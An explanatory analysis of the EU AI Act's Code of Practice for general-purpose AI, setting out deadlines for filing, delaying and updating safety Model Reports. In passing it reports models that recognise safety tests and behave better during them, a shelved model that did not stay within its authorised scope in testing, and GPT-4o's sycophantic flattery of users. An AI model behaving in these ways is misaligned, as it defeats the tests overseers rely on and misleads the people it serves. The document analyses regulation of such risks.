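# When safety reports are due, updated and reduced under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

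## The EU rules for the most capable AI models and the report they require

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many such products run, and the companies that develop them ("providers" in legal language). The European Commission alone supervises these models, through its AI Office. Providers of the most capable models have extra safety duties, and since July 2025 a Code of Practice has set out one way to meet them. A provider that follows the Code and releases such a model sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report"). In it, the provider explains how it assessed the model's most serious risks, what it did to reduce them, and why it considers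 the remaining risk acceptable.

### Which models have the extra duties

The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody can measure this directly, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is 10^23, a hundred times lower. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025)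 gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above 10^25.

A provider whose model crosses that threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties only if they carry no systemic risk.

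Article 55 of the Act sets four duties. The provider must evaluate its model to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft. CSET called the Act "relatively vague" on how to carry out these duties. None of the four mentions a pre-release safety report. The Model Report and all its deadlines come from the Code.

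### What signing the Code does and doesn't do

Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the safety part of the Code, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures, and puts much of the technical detail in appendices.

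Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it and relies on it to show compliance with the Act is a Signatory. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Signatory gets less administrative work and more legal certainty than a provider that proves compliance another way.

That certainty is limited, because the chapter's own statement of objectives has Signatories recognise that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET was therefore wrong to write in 2025 that the Code offers this presumption, under which regulators would take adherence to the Code as compliance with the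 Act. Recital 41 also explains why lawmakers removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act, a formal legal step that CSET had still expected. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have found the Code to be an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

Filing every report on time does not guarantee that a Signatory complies with Article 55. A developer that never signed the Code could comply without writing a Model Report in the Code's form if it performs the article's four duties by other adequate means.

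In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories included 21 companies, such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A month later, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Signing has little bearing on safety reports for many of the 21, because the Commission expects the Safety and Security chapter to matter only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

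The Act also applies to companies that have not signed the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December 2026, Mätzler draws on his work representing providers. He interprets the AI Office as now expecting every provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

### The full risk assessment

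A Signatory works with two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework is a standing description of how the company manages systemic risk across all its models, including the levels of risk it will accept. The Model Report applies that Framework to one model and records the outcome of what the Code calls a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. Measure 1.2 divides this process into four steps, which a Signatory must complete at least before it places a model on the market and again when certain grounds for an update arise.

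1. **Identify the risks.** The Signatory draws up a list of risks that could stem from the model, looking across public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Four risks are always on the list. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. Another is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The others are cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. For each risk the Signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.
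2. **Analyse each risk.** It gathers outside information such as research literature and incident records, tests the model, traces the routes by which harm could occur, and estimates how probable and how severe that harm would be.
3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria laid down in its Framework and adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
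4. **Mitigate and reassess.** If a risk is not acceptable, the Signatory adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It may proceed with the model only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

For cyber offence, for example, a Signatory might write a scenario in which a small criminal group uses the model to find and exploit a flaw in hospital software. It would then measure how well the model finds and exploits such flaws when given the tools and prompting that a real attacker could obtain. If the model reached a capability tier considered too dangerous without safeguards under the Framework, the Signatory might filter requests or limit access to vetted users. It would then test whether those safeguards hold when someone tries to break them.

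Testing takes the most time. Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluators to have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators, with no financial or managerial dependence on the developer, must also test the model, with some exceptions. A Signatory may express its risk estimates as probabilities and sums in euros, but a rating such as "moderate" also meets the requirement. A Signatory need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which saves a good deal of work.

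Each company also sets its own limits. CSET considered it a safeguard that Signatories define their risk tiers in advance, because a company then can't loosen its standards just before a release. The safeguard is real but weaker than CSET implied, because Signatories can revise the Framework. They can't do so quietly, though, since they must record how and why they changed it and give the AI Office the new version.

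### What goes into a Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify what the report must contain. Measure 7.1 covers the model's design, training and capabilities, how people use it, which versions are available, and the principles it should follow, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything). Under Measure 7.2, the Signatory explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and with what safety margin, names the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and describes how it decided to go ahead. Measure 7.3 requires the results of the risk analysis and of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also requires a description of the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over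 the next six months. A Signatory that relies on a comparison with an earlier model must justify the comparison here. Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no external evaluator took part. Measure 7.5 covers changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that opens new ways to improve models, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

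One report may cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others, and smaller companies may give less detail. The full report goes to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit because it leaves outsiders little chance to examine how a developer reached its conclusions.

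### What counts as a model, and when it is on the market

In the Act, placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a business activity, even if users pay nothing, so it happens only once for each model. A developer that is still testing a model in-house has not yet placed it on the market, although Signatories also commit to assess and reduce risks during development.

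"Model" is the trickier term because a single model usually exists in many versions, which may be tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools, or fitted with different safeguards. In risk assessment, it generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same ones with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use, so a developer can't assess only the well-guarded version it sells. When a Signatory compares two models, however, "model" means a single version of each. The glossary gives examples of versions but no test for when a changed version becomes a new model. This matters to a company that ships changes constantly, because a new model needs its own Model Report, while a changed version of an old one may need only an update.

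### When the rules apply

The duties arrived in stages, as the Future of Life Institute's overview sets out:

| Date | What begins |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of new general-purpose models must comply with the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply as well |

For a year, providers had these duties but faced no penalty for neglecting them. That period has ended, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

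The Digital Omnibus did not change this timetable, although press coverage often treats it as a general postponement. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking AI-made content. Its recitals on timing describe no change for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) still dates the duties on these models from August 2025 and the power to fine their providers from August 2026. The amendment that matters for the Model Report concerns the legal standing of codes of practice.

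### Speed and comparison

If a round of testing takes four weeks, a developer that releases a model every few weeks may be testing the next model before it has finished writing up the last one. Can it meet the Code's deadlines for filing and updating Model Reports without delaying its releases or letting the reports fall behind them?

Under the Code, a Signatory that shows a model to be about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, is exempt from some duties, including external evaluation. But the Signatory itself chooses the earlier model and the benchmarks, and judges the result. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), The Future Society and other civil society groups objected that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The comparison rule relies on such a declaration,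 and it is unclear whether a developer could use it to release a riskier model with fewer checks.

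## When a Model Report is due

A Signatory must give the AI Office its report on a new model by the time it places the model on the EU market, although the full report may arrive up to three weeks later. Before placing the model on the market, it must also notify the Commission, approve its Framework and finish the full risk assessment. The notification usually comes months before release.

### From notification to release

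Article 52(1) of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers often know this before training starts. Companies plan and reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. They must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise must keep tracking how much computation they actually use in case the model crosses it later.

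In the notification, the provider gives the amount of computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at that number, which may be off by up to 30%. The provider need not include anything about the model's risks. If the provider argues in the notification that its model is an exception, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The guidelines also explain when a release involves a new model, which the Code leaves open. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. On this reading, a provider that trains its released model further and sells the result under a new name has not placed a new model on the market. It may have to send the AI Office an updated report, which has different deadlines. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines,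 although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a Signatory to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Confirming means obtaining the internal approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The Signatory must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days.

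If the developer notified the Commission more than six weeks before release, the four-week limit expires first. This will normally be the case when the developer gave notice before training. The two-week limit matters mostly to a developer that finds out late that its model has crossed the threshold. A developer with earlier models on the market should already have a Framework, which it must keep up to date and reassess at least every 12 months.

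The Signatory must complete the full risk assessment before release, but the Code sets no date for starting it. How early it has to begin depends on the testing. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period, not a fixed minimum. A company could defend a shorter period for a familiar test of a well-understood risk, and it might need longer for a new method. The same standard applies to the company's own testers and to independent external evaluators.

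Finding those evaluators can take as long as the testing. A Signatory may go ahead without them if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

The last deadline is for the Model Report itself. Measure 7.7 requires the Signatory to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model is released, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The Signatory can provide a public link or use a secure channel that the AI Office chooses. The European Commission has providers use a platform called EU SEND for documents about their obligations.

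### The 15-day delay

To make it easier to release a model, Measure 7.7 also allows a Signatory to send the report up to 15 business days late, provided that the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith and the Signatory sends an interim Model Report without delay. The same exception applies to updates.

The interim report has two parts. One contains the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2), including the detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The other covers material changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The company can leave everything else for the full report:

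- the description of the model, its versions and its system prompt (Measure 7.1);
- the test results, the random samples of inputs and outputs, and the description of safeguards and security (Measure 7.3);
- the reports from external evaluators and security reviewers (Measure 7.4).

A company might argue in an interim report that the risk of cyber offence is acceptable because filters block requests for attacks and only vetted users have access to the strongest version. The AI Office would have this argument on release day but might not receive the scores showing how capable the model is and how often the filters failed until three weeks later. A company that relies on a comparison with an earlier, safe model could also hold back its justification for that comparison until then, because Measure 7.3 covers it.

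A Signatory that delays its Model Report must still complete the risk assessment before release. Measure 7.7 lets it postpone "providing the AI Office with a Model Report", but the duty to complete the assessment is in Measure 1.2, which has no such exception. Measure 4.2 also bars the Signatory from releasing a model until it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The contents of the interim report support this reading, since nobody can honestly write a detailed justification of acceptable risk, with safety margins, before the tests are finished.

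It is less clear how much of the report may be written after release. Commitment 7 opens with a promise to create the Model Report before placing the model on the market. Read strictly, this means the full report must exist on release day and only its delivery may be late. But a company with a finished report would rarely need three more weeks to send it, so the exception makes more sense if it also covers the writing. Even on this reading, the evidence must exist at release, and the AI Office could ask for it.

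Neither condition is precise. The Code doesn't say how many days "without delay" allows. Because the interim report replaces a document that was due at release, it is safest to send it by then too. The Code also doesn't define good faith or explain how a company can learn the AI Office's view. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, during the first year of the rules, the AI Office would consider companies that followed the Code but had not yet implemented all of it to be acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. If the AI Office now judged that a Signatory was not acting in good faith, the Signatory's report would have been late from the day of release. A cautious company would therefore raise the matter with the AI Office before release, and the guidelines encourage informal contact while a model is still in training.

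### A calendar for one release

Suppose that a Signatory wants to release a new model on Monday 7 September 2026. Counting Monday to Friday as business days, these are the latest dates for each step:

| Latest date | What the Signatory does |
| --- | --- |
| 13 July | Opens a public call for external evaluators, if it needs one |
| 10 August | Gives evaluators access to the model, so that they have 20 business days |
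| 24 August | Confirms its Framework |
| 31 August | Gives the AI Office access to the Framework, if it confirmed it on 24 August |
| 7 September | Completes the full risk assessment, sends the full or interim Model Report, and releases the model |
| 28 September | Sends the full Model Report, if it used the delay |

The notification has no row in the table because its date depends on when the company could foresee crossing the threshold. If the company could foresee this before 27 July, as it almost certainly could, the Framework was due before 24 August.

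If the tests start on 10 August, the 20 business days end on Friday 4 September. That leaves the company only a weekend to weigh the results, decide whether to go ahead and write at least the interim report. If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the company has to add safeguards and reassess. A second full round of 20 business days, if needed, would move the release to 5 October.

The 15-day delay therefore spares fast developers from writing a long document in the last days before release, but it does not shorten the four weeks of testing.

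### Use inside the company

All these dates depend on when a company places its model on the market, and developers often use a model themselves well before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Anthropic also used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in-house before releasing them. If such use counts as placing the model on the market, the Model Report is due when that use begins.

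In its guidelines, the Commission considers a model to be placed on the market if its developer uses it in-house for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to choose which posts its European users see, or to screen job applicants in Dublin, would probably meet that description. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers build the next model would count, because that work could be considered either essential to the company's products or research. The Commission wants to assess each case individually.

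Internal use might count in another way. Under recital 97 of the Act, which the guidelines repeat, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Act's language on putting a system into service extends to a company's "own use". An in-house coding agent is arguably an AI system, because it is a model with tools and access permissions. If so, the model would count as placed on the market from the day employees start working with the agent.

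The main textual objection is that Article 2 applies the Act to those who place general-purpose models on the market, and mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did not find this reading persuasive. It argued that the models leading developers use in-house are already part of AI systems, with all the access they need to do their work.

Two exemptions in the AI Act make it less clear whether a report is due for a model that a company uses in-house before release. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This is a poor fit for a model that the company also intends to sell, and Kwon and Casper regard the exemption as narrow. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which gives developers a better argument, because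 they can describe months of in-house use as testing. Recital 97, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, supports both sides. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo calls the question open. A company that runs a commercial service on an unreleased model has a weak argument that no report is due, but one that uses the model only for research has a reasonable case.

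If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the full report would be due when internal use starts. A company can place a model on the market only once, so the later public launch would fall under the rules for updates.

Signatories have duties during this period whichever reading is right. Under the Code, they may continue to develop or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable, and they run lighter tests at set points. But the AI Office sees little of this. Kwon and Casper observe that the Framework, which describes the company's general approach, is the main document covering internal systems, and that detailed reporting begins when a model reaches the market. Companies must, however, report serious incidents at any stage.

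Models used in-house often have fewer restrictions than the public versions. According to Kwon and Casper, developers commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. The AI Office may therefore have the least information about a model when that model has the most freedom to act.

### Restricted previews

Some developers first offer a model to a limited group of users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor its FAQ discusses such previews, but the legal definition of placing on the market suggests that they count. The definition sets no minimum number of users and, as the law firm Freshfields notes, covers free as well as paid access. One of the Commission's examples of placing on the market is a developer copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure,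 which may involve a single customer.

Two provisions of the Code also treat a limited release as a cautious way of putting a model on the market. One lists limiting access to vetted users and then gradually expanding it as a possible safety measure. The other tells Signatories to restrict how they make a model available if its risks would otherwise be unacceptable. If a limited release fell outside the rules, a developer could offer a powerful model to its largest European customers as a "preview" for a year without filing a report.

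A developer could reply that a preview is testing and so falls under Article 2(8). This argument is plausible if outsiders receive the model only to look for flaws and report back, as external evaluators do, but much weaker if they use it for their own business. Whether Claude Mythos Preview required a Model Report in April depends on whether anyone in the EU had access and what they were allowed to do with it.

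A Model Report can become due even if the developer previews the model only outside the EU. If an American software company with early access builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, the Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market from that point and the developer to be responsible for it. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the software company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. A developer that wants to postpone its Model Report therefore needs to include this exclusion in its preview terms.

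### No approval before release

The AI Office does not approve the model at any point in this sequence. The Signatory confirms its own Framework, judges its own risks and decides whether to release the model. It must state in the Framework whether governments have any influence on that decision, but the Code does not require them to have any. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, request safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code gives it no power to delay a release while it reads the report.

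Regulators in other industries get information earlier. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must send trial plans and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Both regulators receive evidence while the risks are still poorly understood. The comparison supports giving regulators early access to information more directly than it supports giving them a veto.

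The argument for a veto is strongest when harm cannot be undone. The Code recognises that a systemic risk may develop faster than safeguards can respond and may be irreversible. A recall achieves little once a developer has published a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have copied them. If a company published them on 7 September and used the 15-day delay, copies could circulate for three weeks before the AI Office saw any test results.

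There are also good reasons why the Code has no approval step. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with duties that the Act already imposes, and Article 55 does not require permission before release. A licence requirement in the Code would apply only to companies that sign it, and would give companies a strong reason not to sign. A single approval may also not achieve much for a model that keeps changing, since Kwon and Casper criticise existing rules for relying on checks at a single point in time.

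Staffing is another obstacle to an approval process. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs who led the drafting called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computation threshold within a few years. With too few experts, an approval process would either delay releases for months or become a formality. A formality could be worse than no approval, because a company could cite the approval after something went wrong.

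These objections to a licence are persuasive, but they don't explain why the evidence arrives so late. A Signatory must confirm its general Framework two weeks before release, yet it may send the test results for the specific model three weeks after release. An earlier deadline for those results would give the AI Office time to raise concerns without giving it a veto. It would also delay developers who finish testing only days before a launch, and the current deadline was chosen to avoid that. For now, the AI Office sees the results before release only if a company volunteers them or the Commission asks for them.

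## When a Model Report must be updated

Signatories commit to keeping their Model Reports current after release. They must update a report when they have good reason to think that its argument that the model's risk is acceptable no longer holds. They must also send an update every six months for their most capable models, unless an exception applies. A new model needs its own report, so before a release, a developer has to know whether it has built a new model or changed an existing one.

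### New model or changed model

When a Model Report must be updated depends on the large pre-training run, because the European Commission treats everything that a developer, or another company acting on its behalf, makes from one such run as the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers work in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. They may train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), store a model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run (quantisation), or merge the parameters of several models.

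Suppose a company sells Model 5 in June, Model 5.5 in August and Model 6 in October. It made Model 5.5 by training Model 5 further, and Model 6 from a new pre-training run. Model 5.5 is therefore a change to Model 5, while Model 6 is a new model that needs its own report, regardless of their names or how much each improves on the one before. Outsiders can't tell whether a model is new or changed unless the company discloses which pre-training run it came from.

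Companies that modify someone else's model face a different test. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a customer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it has made a new model. The original developer could use the same amount, or several times as much, and the result could still count as the same model.

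The guidelines mention distillation but don't explain when a distilled model counts as new. Such a model has its own parameters and may have had a large training run, but it learned from an older model's output. The guidelines also don't explain which model a merger of two separately trained models belongs to. A company could defend either answer in each case, so it would be sensible to ask the AI Office.

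The guidelines don't bind providers, but Signatories have less room than other companies to disagree with them, because in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, Signatories agree to interpret the Code in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act.

The deadlines differ as follows:

| | New model | Deliberate change to a model on the market | Outside event or new discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
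| Is a report or update necessary? | Always | If it materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | If it materially undermines the case for acceptable risk |
| Full risk assessment | Before release | Before release of the change | Within a reasonable time |
| Access for the AI Office | By release | Within five business days of the company confirming the update | Within five business days of the company confirming the update |
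| Possible delay | 15 business days, with an interim report | 15 business days, with an interim report | 15 business days, with an interim report |

If a change is material, the company saves little testing by treating the release as a change to an existing model rather than as a new model, because it must complete the full risk assessment first either way. It does avoid a new notification to the Commission and the Framework deadline two weeks before release, and the AI Office may see the update a few days after launch. The company saves more work when a change is not material, because no update is needed, whereas even an unremarkable new model needs a report.

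### What makes an update necessary

Under Measure 7.6, a Signatory must update its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined", even without proof that the model has become dangerous. The requirement depends on whether the argument in the report still holds, so the same event may require an update from one Signatory but not another.

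Suppose two companies have models that might help with cyber-attacks. The first argued in its report that its model is too weak at finding software flaws to help an attacker much. The second conceded that its model is good at this but argued that its filters prevent misuse. If researchers publish a way around such filters, only the second company has to reconsider its argument. If further training makes both models much better at finding flaws, the first company's argument fails, but the second's may still be sound if its filters still work. More can also change before a company that left a wide safety margin needs to update its report.

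The Code gives five examples of grounds for an update. One is the occurrence of a condition listed in the report as one that would make the justification fail. The company with the filters might have listed a rise in the share of harmful requests that get through. Drafting these conditions narrowly would do little to help a company avoid updates, because the general test also applies to unlisted events.

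Another ground for an update is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to. The Code mentions further training, additional tools and more computation when the model answers. A company that lets a released chatbot run programs on users' computers may therefore need to update its report even if it hasn't trained the model further. The wording includes changes that "will" happen, so a company can't wait to see the effects of a planned change before updating the report.

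The way people use the model may also change materially, or customers may build it into new kinds of products. The developer may be slow to find out about these changes, so the Code requires it to monitor the model after release, partly to learn when an update is necessary. Monitoring can draw on, for example, user feedback, public forums and the work of outside researchers.

Serious incidents and near misses also count, whether they involve the model itself or a similar one. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

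The remaining example is evidence suggesting that the assessment was materially inaccurate, such as when test results turn out to be a poor guide to behaviour outside the test or much better methods appear. If researchers showed that models recognise a widely used safety test and behave better during it, every company that relied on that test might have to update its reports, even though no model had changed.

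It is unclear whether an event of one of these kinds always requires an update. The Code lists them as examples of grounds for believing that the justification has failed, which suggests that it always does. But an incident that the safeguards contained exactly as planned may confirm the justification. For incidents, Measure 1.3 supports the stricter reading, because it requires a company to reassess its Framework after incidents and near misses if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are not acceptable, and Measure 7.6 has no such qualification. A company that decides against an update after a serious incident should therefore at least be able to show why its argument still holds.

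Splitting one large change into several small ones is unlikely to let a company avoid updating its Model Report. The test is whether the justification in the report still holds, and the company wrote that justification for the model as it was at the time. Several small changes can together undermine it even if none does so alone. The company therefore has to keep measuring the total change since the report, which a team could miss if it compares each version only with the previous one.

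### How quickly the update must follow

Whenever a company must update its Model Report, Measure 1.2 requires it to repeat the full risk assessment, except for the parts that are still appropriate. The old capability scores may still be valid if only the model's use has changed, but the company will have to rerun most of the tests if further training has made the model more capable.

After an outside event, the company should complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" of learning about the event. The Code doesn't specify a number of days. Since 20 business days is appropriate for most testing under the Code, a month or more seems defensible when the company needs new tests, and a much shorter time when it doesn't. This deadline applies only to the report. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to take appropriate measures, such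 as restricting or withdrawing the model, before it goes on.

If a company deliberately changes the model and puts the changed version on the market, it must complete the full risk assessment and the updated report before release. This affects fast developers most. A company that wants to release a materially stronger version every three weeks can't fit a new four-week round of tests between releases, so it has to reuse earlier results, test several versions at once or release less often. A company that uses the changed version only in-house doesn't have to meet the pre-release deadline and has a reasonable time to update the report.

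Once the company has confirmed the update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The update must include a changelog that describes how and why the report has changed, with a version number and a date.

The 15-business-day delay is also available for updates, on the same conditions as for a first report, but it is unclear when the 15 days begin. If a company confirms an update on Friday 4 September 2026 and releases the changed model the following Monday, the AI Office should have access by 11 September. With the delay, the deadline becomes 2 October if the 15 days run from 11 September, or 25 September if they run from the confirmation. Under either reading, the company must complete the update before it releases the change, as Measure 7.6 expressly requires. Companies can argue that the delay for a new model covers some of the writing as well as the delivery, but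 this requirement makes that argument weaker for updates.

### The six-month update

A Signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months on each of its own most capable models on the market. The Code doesn't say how many models that includes, but the plural suggests more than one. A company whose strongest coding model differs from its strongest biology model would find it hard to justify leaving either out.

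This duty applies even if nothing has undermined the report. The main argument against a fixed date is that it takes safety staff away from testing to write about models whose risks haven't changed. In its favour, a company may fail to notice that its argument has weakened, or may have reasons not to look, and a fixed date makes it look. The exceptions remove much of the unnecessary work. Any one of them is enough:

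- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the company last sent the report or an update.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk that the company has identified.

A change makes an update necessary under the general rule only if it is material, but the exception for unchanged models doesn't include the word "material". Read strictly, a model loses the exception if the company gives it one new tool or adjusts its tone. Companies that adjust their models constantly will rarely qualify. The exception for similarly safe models requires a successful comparison for each risk, so a company that can make the comparison for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation must still update its Model Report.

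The exceptions apply only to the six-month deadline. If someone finds a reliable way to bypass an unchanged model's safeguards, the company may need to update the report under the general rule, even if the model is five years old or a successor is due next week.

### If the next model never arrives

The exception for a forthcoming model depends on a company's promise, and the Code has no rule for a company that doesn't keep it. Plans do change at short notice. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

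Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI owed a six-month update on an older model on 20 September but skipped it because it expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra by mid-October, and then decided not to release the new model because it had doubts about it. If the exception depends on what the company honestly planned on the due date, OpenAI would owe no update until the following March, a year after its last report, and the AI Office would have only an old report for months. If the exception depends on what actually happens, the update was due on 20 September and is already late, which would penalise OpenAI for that decision.

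A better reading is that the exception postpones the update. The exception presumably exists because a report on a more capable model will arrive within weeks and make an update on the old model less useful. That reason no longer applies once the company drops the plan, so the update should become due then, or at the latest when the month ends. The Code supports this reading because it has Signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company can protect itself by preparing the update anyway, or by telling the AI Office as soon as its plans change.

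If the shelved model came from the same pre-training run as the one already on sale, the Commission would consider them one model, and a company can place a model on the market only once. Read literally, "a more capable model" would not include a stronger version of the same model, so the exception would never have applied. The company would owe the six-month update on the old version and, a few weeks later, another for the new one. It would be sensible for the AI Office to accept a single update for both.

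The reason for shelving a model may also matter for models still on sale. If the shelved model exceeded the limits of its task in testing, the developer has reason to check whether a closely related released model does the same. The findings could require an update under the general rule, regardless of the six-month date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a further-trained version of GPT-4o, a model widely used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

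None of the rules applied yet, but the case is a good test of Measure 7.6 because developers routinely make this kind of change.

Under the Commission's guidelines, this was a change to an existing model. The change was deliberate because OpenAI meant to train and release the new version, though it did not intend the flattery. If the change required a Model Report update, OpenAI would have had to complete that update, including the full risk assessment, before 25 April.

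It is harder to decide whether the change required an update. Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly under any of the four risks that every Signatory must assess. The nearest is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Flattery that a model learned because users rewarded it in training is not obviously strategic. However, the Code also has companies consider risks to public mental health when they draw up their list of risks. If a report had called those risks acceptable because the model didn't encourage users' delusions, it would no longer have been sound after the change.

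Before release, OpenAI had good test results and a few uneasy testers, which is weak evidence that the safety case had failed. User complaints after release were much stronger evidence, but they came too late for OpenAI to finish an update before release. The rule is weak here because a company that doesn't test for a tendency may not realise that the tendency has changed, and so may release the change without updating its Model Report and without clearly breaking the Code. The six-month update would reveal the gap only if someone looked for it.

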